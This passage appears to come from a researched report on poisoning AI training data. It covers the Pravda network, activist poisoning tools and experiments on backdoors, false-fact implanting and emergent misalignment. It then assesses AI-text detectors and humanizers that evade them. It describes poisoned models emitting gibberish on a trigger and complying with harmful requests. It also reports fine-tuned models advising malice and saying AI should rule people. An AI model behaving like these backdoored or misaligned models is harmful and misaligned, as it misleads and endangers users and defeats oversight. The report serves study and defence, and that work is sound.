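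The same method shows that adverts are not a workable way to get false claims into training data. Advertisers can pay to appear on thousands of sites they don't own, but Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that fetch adverts. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most adverts appeared, but in separate frames whose text stayed out of the page's own text. None of the text in the page itself came from an advertiser. The second probability is therefore practically zero, which makes the product practically zero too.

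All of these figures come from simulation. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites and used one openly documented pipeline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish their pipelines. A commercial developer might already strip comments, or might crawl sites that Common Crawl never visits, so the estimate could be too high or too low for its models.

### The Pravda network

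The most discussed real-world attempt is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites with no connection to the newspaper of that name. It has about 150 domains and has published about 3.6 million articles, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites copy their material from other sources, including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

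Copying so much text makes little sense as a way to win readers, so researchers suspected that it was meant for software. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers wrote of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) goes further and calls the network "almost certainly" intended to shape models' responses. Both conclusions are inferences from how the sites behave, since no instructions from the network's operators have become public.

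NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether ten leading chatbots would repeat false claims spread by a Moscow-based network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers, identified them as disinformation in 48%, and were inconclusive in 18%.

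Academic researchers who ran their own audit later in 2025 disputed the explanation. The four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in about 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in about 8%. The researchers attributed these cases to gaps in reliable coverage. If reputable outlets have written nothing about an obscure claim, a search returns only the pages that promote it, and the chatbot uses them. On this view, warnings about manipulation overstate the threat, and the remedy is more trustworthy writing on neglected subjects. The researchers called their audit preliminary and narrow. Its percentages are not directly comparable with those of the earlier audit, because the questions and the chatbots differed.

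The disagreement is partly about intent. The network's owners could be trying to groom chatbots but succeeding only on topics nobody else has written about. That limit is not very reassuring for expert subjects, because a search on a topic like a rare drug interaction finds only a few pages.

Both audits are better evidence about retrieval than about training. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, and some answers cited its pages, which suggests that the chatbot looked them up while answering. To show an effect through training, a researcher would have to find the false claims in answers that a model gave without searching, and rule out other sources for them. Ruling out other sources is difficult because the network copies material that Russian state media have already published.

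The closest evidence that the Pravda network influences models through training comes from DFRLab, which found the network's content in Common Crawl and reports further signs that language models had taken it in. Entering the archive is only the first step in the path that Graf and colleagues measured, and a developer can still block the content after that. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an openly released multilingual model, reports removing domains that the EU has sanctioned, including the Pravda network, and filtering Russian-language pages on topics where Russian law suppresses other views. The TildeOpen team believed that no developer had done this before. There is evidence that the network affects chatbots through search, though researchers dispute how much, and that its pages reach the raw material for training. It remains unproven that training on those pages changes a model's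 answers.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a newer case that looks similar, in which the website of a supposed American think tank published about a hundred reports, more than half a million words in total, in nine days. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm built the site with money from the Israeli government. The article warns that such text gets into training data, where its source is lost. That is possible, but the article offers no evidence that it has happened here.

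### When governments publish the news

Researchers have evidence that political material can change models through training, but that evidence concerns ordinary state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, some of open training data and models and some of commercial systems. News produced by the Chinese state was 41 times as common as Chinese-language Wikipedia in a typical training set, they write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*. When they trained a model further on such text, its answers showed a more favourable view of the Chinese government, according to the summary by Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*.

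A government that controls its newspapers fills the web with its version of events for its own citizens, and crawlers collect it even if nobody meant it for a model. This isn't data poisoning, but it shows what the Pravda network's operators might hope to achieve if enough of their pages passed the filters.

The experiment gives direct evidence only for the model that the researchers trained. They cannot see what commercial developers train on, so their audits of those systems in 2023 and 2024 relied on indirect signs, such as whether a model could reproduce phrases typical of state media. Solomon Messing, one of the team, later repeated the phrase test on newer models, which completed the phrases at substantially higher rates. The newer models also did better on ordinary web text, so the change may reflect better memory in general. A model that remembers a phrase also does not necessarily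 adopt the opinion in it.

The share of state media in a corpus depends heavily on the language. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart for pages from outlets in a database of state and public media. These made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages. Not all of these pages are propaganda, since the database includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 58.5% of the Uyghur pages in this category, or roughly a tenth of all Uyghur pages.

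The mix of sources can also change when honest publishers leave. Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the steep rise after 2024 to publishers blocking crawlers, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. These figures use the 2025 labels for every year, which classify one large American broadcaster as controlled, a recent change. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

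Li and colleagues tested influence using retrieval. When they gave a system articles from a country's state media and asked it about territorial disputes, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write largely for foreigners.

### Activists who want to spoil the data

Some opponents of AI openly say they want to damage models. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai, founded in January 2026, post invented news in the hope that models will learn it. The group had about 45,000 subscribers when Tom's Guide published *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*.

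That headline refers to the group's best-known success. In June 2026 its members circulated a story that Trump had caught rabies from a bite by his vice president, and DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers from web pages, told users that he had died. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a false news article, so the claim almost certainly came from retrieval rather than training, although AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes the model as having absorbed it. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the result. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a journalist whose hoax showed that AI search can pick up a planted page in less than a day. A new claim reaches a model's parameters only when the developer next trains it. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken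 no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire.

Other activists build tools that act on crawlers directly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three such tools. Two are "tarpits", which waste a crawler's time by leading it through an endless maze of generated pages. The third, Poison Fountain, supplies faulty text and code that a website can show to crawlers in place of its own pages. Three reviewers examined 322 samples of Poison Fountain's output and found at least one defect, such as an invented fact or faulty logic, in 68% of them. They found no errors in the rest.

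Zhang and colleagues then searched Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026 for pages served by tools of this kind. They confirmed 564 distinct documents, 550 from two tarpits and 14 from Poison Fountain. A single Common Crawl release contains around two billion pages. They also found one tarpit page, saved in early 2025, in the published FineWeb corpus. This is firm evidence that activists' output can reach a training set, but one page of incoherent text is very unlikely to affect a model.

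The filters would not necessarily stop a larger supply of faulty code. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the curation pipeline of StarCoder2, an open programming model. The pipeline kept 93.6% of the faulty files, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But StarCoder2's developers collected their code from such sites, not from web pages, so the 93.6% applies only to faulty files that someone has already put on a site where a developer will collect them.

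There is also little evidence that many people are poisoning training data. Data poisoning accounted for 4.6% of the actions against AI that Zhang and colleagues identified in the Reddit communities devoted to the conflict, and many of those posts only discussed the tools. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in its group. All three sites whose output reached Common Crawl belonged to people who had built the tools. The researchers checked one site where somebody else had installed Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it.

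## How much false material changes what a model says?

A few hundred planted documents can change a model's behaviour or do almost nothing, depending on what they contain. A backdoor links a new behaviour to a trigger, such as a string of characters that rarely appears in ordinary text, so little else in the training data conflicts with it. But a false drug dose conflicts with all the pages in the training data that give the right one.

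Suppose again that 90 pages in a corpus say to take methotrexate weekly and ten say daily. Someone also plants 250 documents in which nonsense follows an invented word. The developer then collects ten times as much ordinary text, including 900 correct pages about methotrexate. The share of pages with "daily" falls from 10% to about 1%, but nonsense still follows the invented word every time it appears. In general, if k documents make a claim and m documents contradict it, training pushes the model towards giving the claim a probability of about

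k / (k + m)

The value of m grows with the corpus for a well-known fact but stays practically zero for a rare trigger. The formula is only approximate, but it explains much of the difference between the experiments.

### Backdoors

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

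The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every model size tested. The trigger then raised the perplexity of the models' text by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates noticeably degraded text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The number is close to the roughly 300 exposures over which small models learned invented facts in the pretraining experiment described earlier. That may be a coincidence, since the models and tests differed. But a backdoor, like an invented fact, is new information that nothing else in the corpus contradicts, so a model might need a similar number of examples to learn it.

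Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever the share. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where they taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

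The researchers did not test models above 13 billion parameters, and they note that more complex behaviours may need more documents. They also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, which might remove the backdoor. Earlier findings are mixed. One group found that gibberish backdoors survived post-training in models of up to seven billion parameters. Another found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but it had not planted them during pretraining. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

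Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, argues that getting any chosen text into a developer's corpus is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents. Graf and colleagues use 250 documents as the target when they estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to comment on. But the documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens, while the test comments averaged about 37 words, or roughly 50 tokens. 250 comments would therefore contain about 3% as much text as 250 of the planted documents, and it is unclear whether they would have the same effect.

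### False medical claims

For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced part of The Pile, an open corpus that includes biomedical papers and web text, with machine-written articles containing medical misinformation. They then trained language models on the result. In some training runs, the articles covered topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. In others, they covered only vaccines and made up as little as 0.001%.

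Clinicians then read passages from the poisoned models and from models trained on the original corpus, without knowing which model wrote each one, and judged whether each passage could harm a patient. The lowest dose, about 2,000 short articles totaling one million of 100 billion tokens, increased harmful content by 4.8%. At the higher doses, the models also produced more harmful text about medical topics that the false articles had not targeted.

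The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the standard tests developers use for medical models. This is unsurprising because the tests cover all of medicine. If ten questions in a test of 1,000 concern vaccines, a model that gets all ten wrong loses one percentage point. The tests are also mostly multiple-choice, whereas the clinicians read the models' free-form text.

Alber and colleagues planted more than twice as many tokens as Souly and colleagues did with 250 documents, yet had a much weaker effect. The k/(k + m) formula would predict this, because The Pile already contained a lot of accurate writing about vaccines. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies measured very different things: Alber and colleagues used clinicians' judgements of harm, and Souly and colleagues used the rise in perplexity.

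### Share or number

If the effect of a false claim depends on its share of the corpus, an attacker needs more documents as developers train on more text. To reach 0.001% of a corpus of ten trillion tokens, the attacker would need 100 million false tokens, or about 200,000 articles of the length that Alber and colleagues used. If the effect depends on the number of documents instead, 2,000 might still be enough for a corpus of that size.

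Graf and colleagues ran training experiments that help to separate the two. They wrote short question-and-answer pairs favouring one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna, and mixed 40 of them, repeated many times, into the pretraining text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then used 20 other pairs to test whether a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. Without planted text, the largest model did so 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance. When planted text made up 0.1% of tokens, it did so 71.5% of the time.

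Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of planted tokens can be worked out from the dose and the size of the model:

| Planted tokens | Model | Share of training tokens | Shift towards the planted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million parameters | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion parameters | 0.001% | 11.2 points |
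| 2.6 million | 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion parameters | 0.01% | 18.7 points |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion parameters | 0.1% | 19.0 points |

The shift follows the number of planted tokens much more closely than their share of the training data. At a share of 0.001%, the larger model shifted almost four times as much as the smaller one and was trained on 20 times as many planted tokens. The three model sizes in between fit this pattern, with small exceptions. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would add to the effect.

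The planted brand preference behaved more like a backdoor than like a false claim about the dose of a well-known drug, probably because few web pages directly address whether a Citroën or a Renault is better on rough roads. The planted answers therefore had little to compete with. The same would apply to expert subjects that few people write about. For example, a false claim about a rare drug interaction might have to outweigh only three case reports, however many trillions of tokens the developer collects on other subjects.

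Post-training removed most of the shift. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned each model on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained no planted text. The shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6 in the largest model and from 18.6 to 7.4 in the smallest. At the two lower doses, the largest model's remaining shifts were 2.3 and 3.3 points, so the remaining shift hardly depended on the dose, and some of it may be noise.

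This result is encouraging, but it concerns a preference between two brands rather than a factual claim. Chat training often teaches a model to give balanced answers to "which is better" questions, which would weaken a brand preference without correcting a factual error such as a wrong dose. The post-training was also simpler than that of commercial developers because it included no reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

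### Overwriting what a model already knows

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the atomic number of gold. They varied the proportion of statements that gave a false answer to measure how the mix of true and false statements affected the models.

When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. Usually, between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither the true nor the false version. Of the remaining answers, somewhat fewer than half were false when true and false statements were evenly mixed, so what the models had learned before still had some effect.

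These percentages are shares of the statements about the chosen facts, because the training text contained nothing else. They cannot be compared with the 0.001% in the medical study, which is a share of all text. Someone who wanted half the statements about gold's atomic number to be wrong would need a false page for every correct one on the web, which is practically impossible, but a handful of pages might be enough for the side effects of an obscure drug.

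Safety researchers sometimes implant a false fact in a model, for example to make it behave as though nobody is testing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how firmly such facts can be implanted. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on documents, written by another model, that presented the false fact as true. They implanted 24 facts, normally one at a time, and usually used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

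One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F). The trained models repeated such claims and also relied on them when writing code or estimating a quantity several steps removed from the claim, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Most implanted facts persisted when the researchers told the model it had been trained on something false, and when a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Giving a reasoning model more time to think did not help it reject them either.

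Plausible false claims were much easier to implant than implausible ones. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law in physics problems, but could label it false when prompted to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim predicted fairly well how successfully the claim could be implanted. A wrong dose such as "methotrexate daily" may therefore be easier to implant than a wrong law of physics, because most people who take tablets take them daily.

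The researchers also varied the number of documents. The model typically learned a false fact from 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and adding more helped it learn blatant falsehoods. Varying the documents' content made little difference when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but it helped the model apply the fact elsewhere. This fits the earlier finding that varied biographies let a model use facts it could otherwise only recite.

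The apparent authority of the source hardly mattered. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and saw no clear difference in the effect. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests, though this also changed other things about the documents besides their apparent authority. The result is worrying for expert data, because a reader would give more weight to a claim from a teaching hospital than to the same claim with no source.

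The range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents is a better guide to what someone who controls a fine-tuning set, such as a dishonest supplier of expert data, could do than to what an outsider could do by planting documents on the web. It does not show how many documents the outsider would need, because half of all the fine-tuning text in these experiments was about a single false fact, and it came after the model had learned everything else. In pretraining, the same documents would be spread among billions of others, and post-training would follow.

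### More documents or more facts

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, also varied the number of documents per fact, but they measured whether training could make a single model treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts and tested it on 80 others that were not in its training data.

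In 8% of its answers before training, the model acted on the new claim without mentioning the prompt. This rose to 21% after training on one document for each of the 40 facts, 28% with 100 documents each, and 32% with 500. Adding more facts raised the rate more. On a set of simple questions, with 100 documents per fact, it rose from 65% after training on 100 facts to 86% after training on 10,000.

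A model can learn a general habit of accepting claims in its prompt, separately from learning any one false fact. The habit was weaker than an implanted fact, and the models gave up the claims more easily when a user pushed back. A model with this habit would be a poor choice for a retrieval system, which puts pages of uncertain quality into the prompt.

### From answers to decisions

Most of these experiments judge a model by asking it about the altered fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether that answer predicts what happens when someone uses the fact. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 statements per country that gave the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France. They also trained matched models on the true capitals for comparison.

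They then used the models in a guessing game. A player tries to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is one of four named cities. The player always chooses by the same rule, so any change in the choice comes from the model's answers.

When the researchers compared the true and false capitals directly, the models trained on false material rated the false one more probable 95.8–100% of the time. But in the game, the player chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with these models than with the truthfully trained ones. Other errors also increased. With Gemma 2 9B, for example, accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the player may choose a third city.

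Conversely, a model sometimes still preferred the true answer when asked but used the false one in a game. In a test with 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one. By analogy, a model might answer "weekly" when asked how often methotrexate is taken and still calculate 30 doses for a month's prescription instead of four.

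A second experiment used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people over various fire offences and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires, but Facebook posts claimed that more than 180 people had been arrested for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 misleading passages, which made up 1.76% of its additional training text, and had it write summaries and briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text.

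Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. The other eight had the same false story with a different number, so a search for "183" would have missed them. The experiment covered one family of claims, and the results ranged from two to eight answers out of 12 across training runs.

Correcting a model afterwards can still leave damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned models further on the true capitals until the models chose the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, these models led to the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance, while models that had never seen the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same extra training. The false statements had replaced the true ones in this test, and the 10.8% figure comes from only three training runs. When the researchers added false statements alongside true ones, which is closer to what happens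 on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

### Damage to other subjects

Training on false facts may also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. In Churina and colleagues' experiments, scores on a test of common sense fell sharply after this training, but fell much less for a comparison model trained without false claims. Scores on tests of truthfulness and safety mostly stayed level, and the largest model even got better at formal logic.

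Tian and Rizoiu's results point mainly to a different cause, which is further training on narrow material, whether true or false. After training on false capitals, one model scored 4.4 percentage points lower on a broad test of about 14,000 questions. But it scored only 0.3 points lower than a model trained on the true capitals, a difference that could be due to chance. Without that comparison, the false facts would have seemed to cause nearly all of the loss.

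Sutradhar and Roger found that models fine-tuned on a single false fact became worse at distinguishing real people, places and things from invented ones, even though their scores on general tests hardly changed.

Wrong answers in fine-tuning can change how a model behaves towards people. Jan Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment" in their 2025 paper of that name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. Its answers to unrelated questions then sometimes included malicious advice or statements that AI should rule over people. Later experiments produced similar behaviour with bad medical, legal and financial advice. The harmful teacher in the number-list experiment described earlier was a model of this kind.

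Wrong content alone does not seem to be enough to cause this effect. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, training on the same code no longer had the effect. One explanation is that harmful advice given without a warning is most typical of a careless or malicious author, and the model learns to write like that author on every subject. OpenAI researchers found some support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where an internal pattern associated with villainous characters became more active in the affected models. They also found that a small share of wrong answers did not produce the effect, and that fairly little further training on good answers largely reversed it.

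A physician's occasional mistakes in otherwise careful work are unlikely to make a model behave maliciously. The risk is greater if much of a small fine-tuning set gives harmful advice, as could happen if a developer bought the set from one bad supplier.

### Evidence for the largest models

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result, so their doses cannot be put on a single scale.

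| Study | Parameters | Stage | Dose | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Pretraining | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger | Worked at every size |
| Alber and colleagues | Up to 4 billion | Pretraining | 0.001% of tokens | Clinicians' judgement of harm | Harmful content up 4.8% |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Pretraining, then fine-tuning on clean examples | 0.1% of tokens | Preference for the planted choice | Up 19.0 points, then 2.6 after fine-tuning |
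| Churina and colleagues | 0.5 to 7 billion | Further pretraining | Half of the statements about each fact | False answers | 27–33% |
| Slocum and colleagues | 70 billion | Fine-tuning | 2,000–10,000 documents per fact | Answers that fit the false fact | Plausible facts typically took hold |
| Tian and Rizoiu | 0.5 to 48 billion | Further pretraining | 1,000 statements per fact | False capital chosen | 95.8–100% in direct tests; up 1.7–14.4 points in the game |
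| Sutradhar and Roger | 8 billion | Fine-tuning | 1–500 documents on each of 40 facts | Acceptance of other facts given in the prompt | 21–32%, up from 8% |

The finding most likely to carry over to the largest models is that teaching a model a backdoor with a rare trigger takes a roughly fixed number of documents. This held while the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold, because clean text does not contain the trigger. But the finding applies to learning the backdoor in pretraining. Souly and colleagues left open whether the backdoor would survive a commercial developer's post-training.

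Implanting facts also seems likely to work in bigger models. Slocum and colleagues did it in a model with 70 billion parameters, and when they compared models of different sizes, it worked at least as well in the larger ones. They caution that more capable systems could behave differently. Emergent misalignment has already appeared in GPT-4o, a commercial model.

There is less reason to rely on the results for false claims in pretraining. Alber and colleagues tested models of up to four billion parameters, and Graf and colleagues tested models of up to 1.3 billion. In Graf's results, larger models lost more of the planted preference in post-training. It would be good news if this trend continued, but five small models are a weak basis for predicting the behaviour of a model hundreds of times larger. None of these experiments followed a false claim from a public web page through a commercial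 developer's filters, pretraining and post-training to an answer that a user would see.

Larger corpora also protect some subjects better than others. Each new crawl brings more correct pages about methotrexate, which makes it harder for a planted false dose to change a model's answer, but it may bring no new pages about a drug that only a few hundred patients take.

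## Can anyone tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text?

A developer who wants genuine case reports in its training data has to distinguish them from machine-written ones, and a company that pays physicians by the hour wants to know that the physicians did the work themselves. Software can check the finished text for signs of machine writing or for a watermark that the chatbot's developer added, and an employer can watch the author at work.

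### What detectors measure

AI-text detectors estimate from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. The oldest kind runs the text through a language model and measures how predictable each token is. Chatbots mostly choose probable words, so their writing tends to have low perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4 have a perplexity of about 1.6. If the author ends on an odd word with a probability of 0.01 instead, it rises to about 4.1.

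Judging a text by its predictability works badly for expert writing, because a sentence like "the usual starting dose is 7.5 mg once a week" is predictable whoever wrote it. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers of English had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. The four detectors that rely on simple word statistics flagged at least 99.8% of them. Another detector, Binoculars, flagged almost none. It compares the text's perplexity with how much two models' predictions differ at the same points, which partly corrects for a predictable subject. But Park and colleagues tested it only on human writing, so a detector that never flagged anything would have got a perfect score.

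Other detectors, including Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine writing. Pangram's makers also look for human texts that it misclassifies and train it on those. Nobody can easily say what such a classifier responds to. A plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector returns only a label and a score, so an accused writer has nothing to check.

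### Tests of commercial detectors

The best commercial detectors now do well on ordinary text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from each of four language models. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as machine-written, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. Pangram and GPTZero missed less than 3% of any model's text, while Originality.ai missed between 3% and 37%, depending on the model. A free detector built on RoBERTa, an older language model, flagged 95% of the human passages, so accuracy varies widely among the detectors available today.

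Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial products on text from newer models. It used 495 passages by 99 published authors and two kinds of machine text. For one kind, the model was given a prompt of only a few words. For the other, it was given five passages by one of these authors and told to imitate the style.

| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain machine text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
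|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% | 29% |

Scientific writing is the closest of these genres to expert data, and the detectors missed about a quarter of the imitations there. The zero error rates may also understate the true rates. By a common rule of thumb, finding no errors in 495 independent passages is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6% (3/495). The true rate could be higher still, because passages by the same author are not fully independent.

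Short texts are harder to classify, and a contractor's one-line reason for preferring an answer is often under 50 words. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero wrongly flagged about 3% of genuine product reviews under that length and missed 1% to 13% of the machine-written ones, depending on which model wrote them. Pangram made fewer errors of both kinds.

### Edited and rewritten text

When a rheumatologist asks a chatbot to correct her English, the result is hard for any detector to classify because the chatbot supplied some of the wording but none of the facts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, and neither detector flagged any of them. After a model improved the prose, using only the abstracts themselves, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The prompt allowed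 more than grammar correction, so these figures may be too high for light editing.

Detectors' results on lightly edited text also depend on which chatbot did the editing. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Originality.ai correctly classified 92% of human-written Arabic articles. After the lightest level of polishing, it classified 90% as human when Claude Sonnet 4 had polished them, but only 23% when GPT-4o had.

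Rewriting machine text can help it escape detection. Karr and colleagues ran their machine-written abstracts through a "humanizer", software sold to make such text pass as human, and both detectors then missed more than 96% of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had used a different humanizer, which got text past GPTZero about half the time or more in most genres but hardly affected Pangram. The same detector can therefore catch text from one humanizer and miss text from another. Pangram says it has internal models that catch nearly all humanized text, but it doesn't release them because they also flag more human writing.

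In Karr's test, an honest author who had a chatbot polish her abstract was far more likely to be flagged than someone who had a model write the abstract and then disguised it.

### Writers working in a second language

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven popular detectors on essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The detectors misclassified more than half of the essays as machine-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) explains that the misclassified essays had low perplexity, meaning their words were easy to predict, probably because the writers had smaller vocabularies. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors misclassified far fewer of them.

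That finding does not seem to hold for the best current products. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. Among applicants from before ChatGPT's release, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% and Pangram from 0.3%. The paper found no sign that false alarms were more common for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. But the essays were 250 to 500 words long, and Turnitin, which sells detection software, has reported more false alarms for non-native writers on texts under 300 words.

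The pattern doesn't hold in every language either. In *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable on average than those by native speakers.

Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. Editing lowered the false-alarm rate of one classifier, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT, which uses word probabilities, from 25.2% to 31.6%. The author and the findings were the same in both versions, so those detectors were responding to style. One of the researchers works for the editing company, which has an interest in the subject, but the mixed results don't clearly favor its service.

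### Human readers

Reviewers on OpenAI's projects have to judge by eye, which some people do better than others. Isley and colleagues showed 100 essays to five admissions officers. Given one human-written and one machine-written essay, the officers would have rated the machine-written one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPTZero supplied the labels for which essays were machine-written, so some may be wrong. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating.

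People who use chatbots a lot are much better at recognising machine-written text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) compared five detectors with five such people, all of whom had experience of teaching, writing or editing. Only one detector, Pangram, outperformed all five people, according to eSchool News (2025). An experienced reviewer may therefore be more useful than a poor detector, but companies would have to test their reviewers to find out which ones can recognise machine-written text.

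### Why a flag can mean so little

Suppose a data company receives 10,000 submissions, of which 5% are machine-written, and its detector catches 90% of those. It flags 450 of the 500. If it also flags 1% of the 9,500 human submissions, that adds 95 false alarms, so 450 of the 545 flagged texts, or 83%, are machine-written. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, there are 475 false alarms, and only 450 of 925 flagged texts, or 49%, are machine-written. In general, if s is the machine-written share, c the share of those texts that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

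share of flagged texts that are machine-written = sc / (sc + (1 − s)f)

When fewer submissions are machine-written, a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong. If only 1% of submissions are machine-written, the rate researchers measured for ChatGPT on Prolific, even the detector with a 1% false alarm rate would be wrong about slightly more than half of the texts it flagged.

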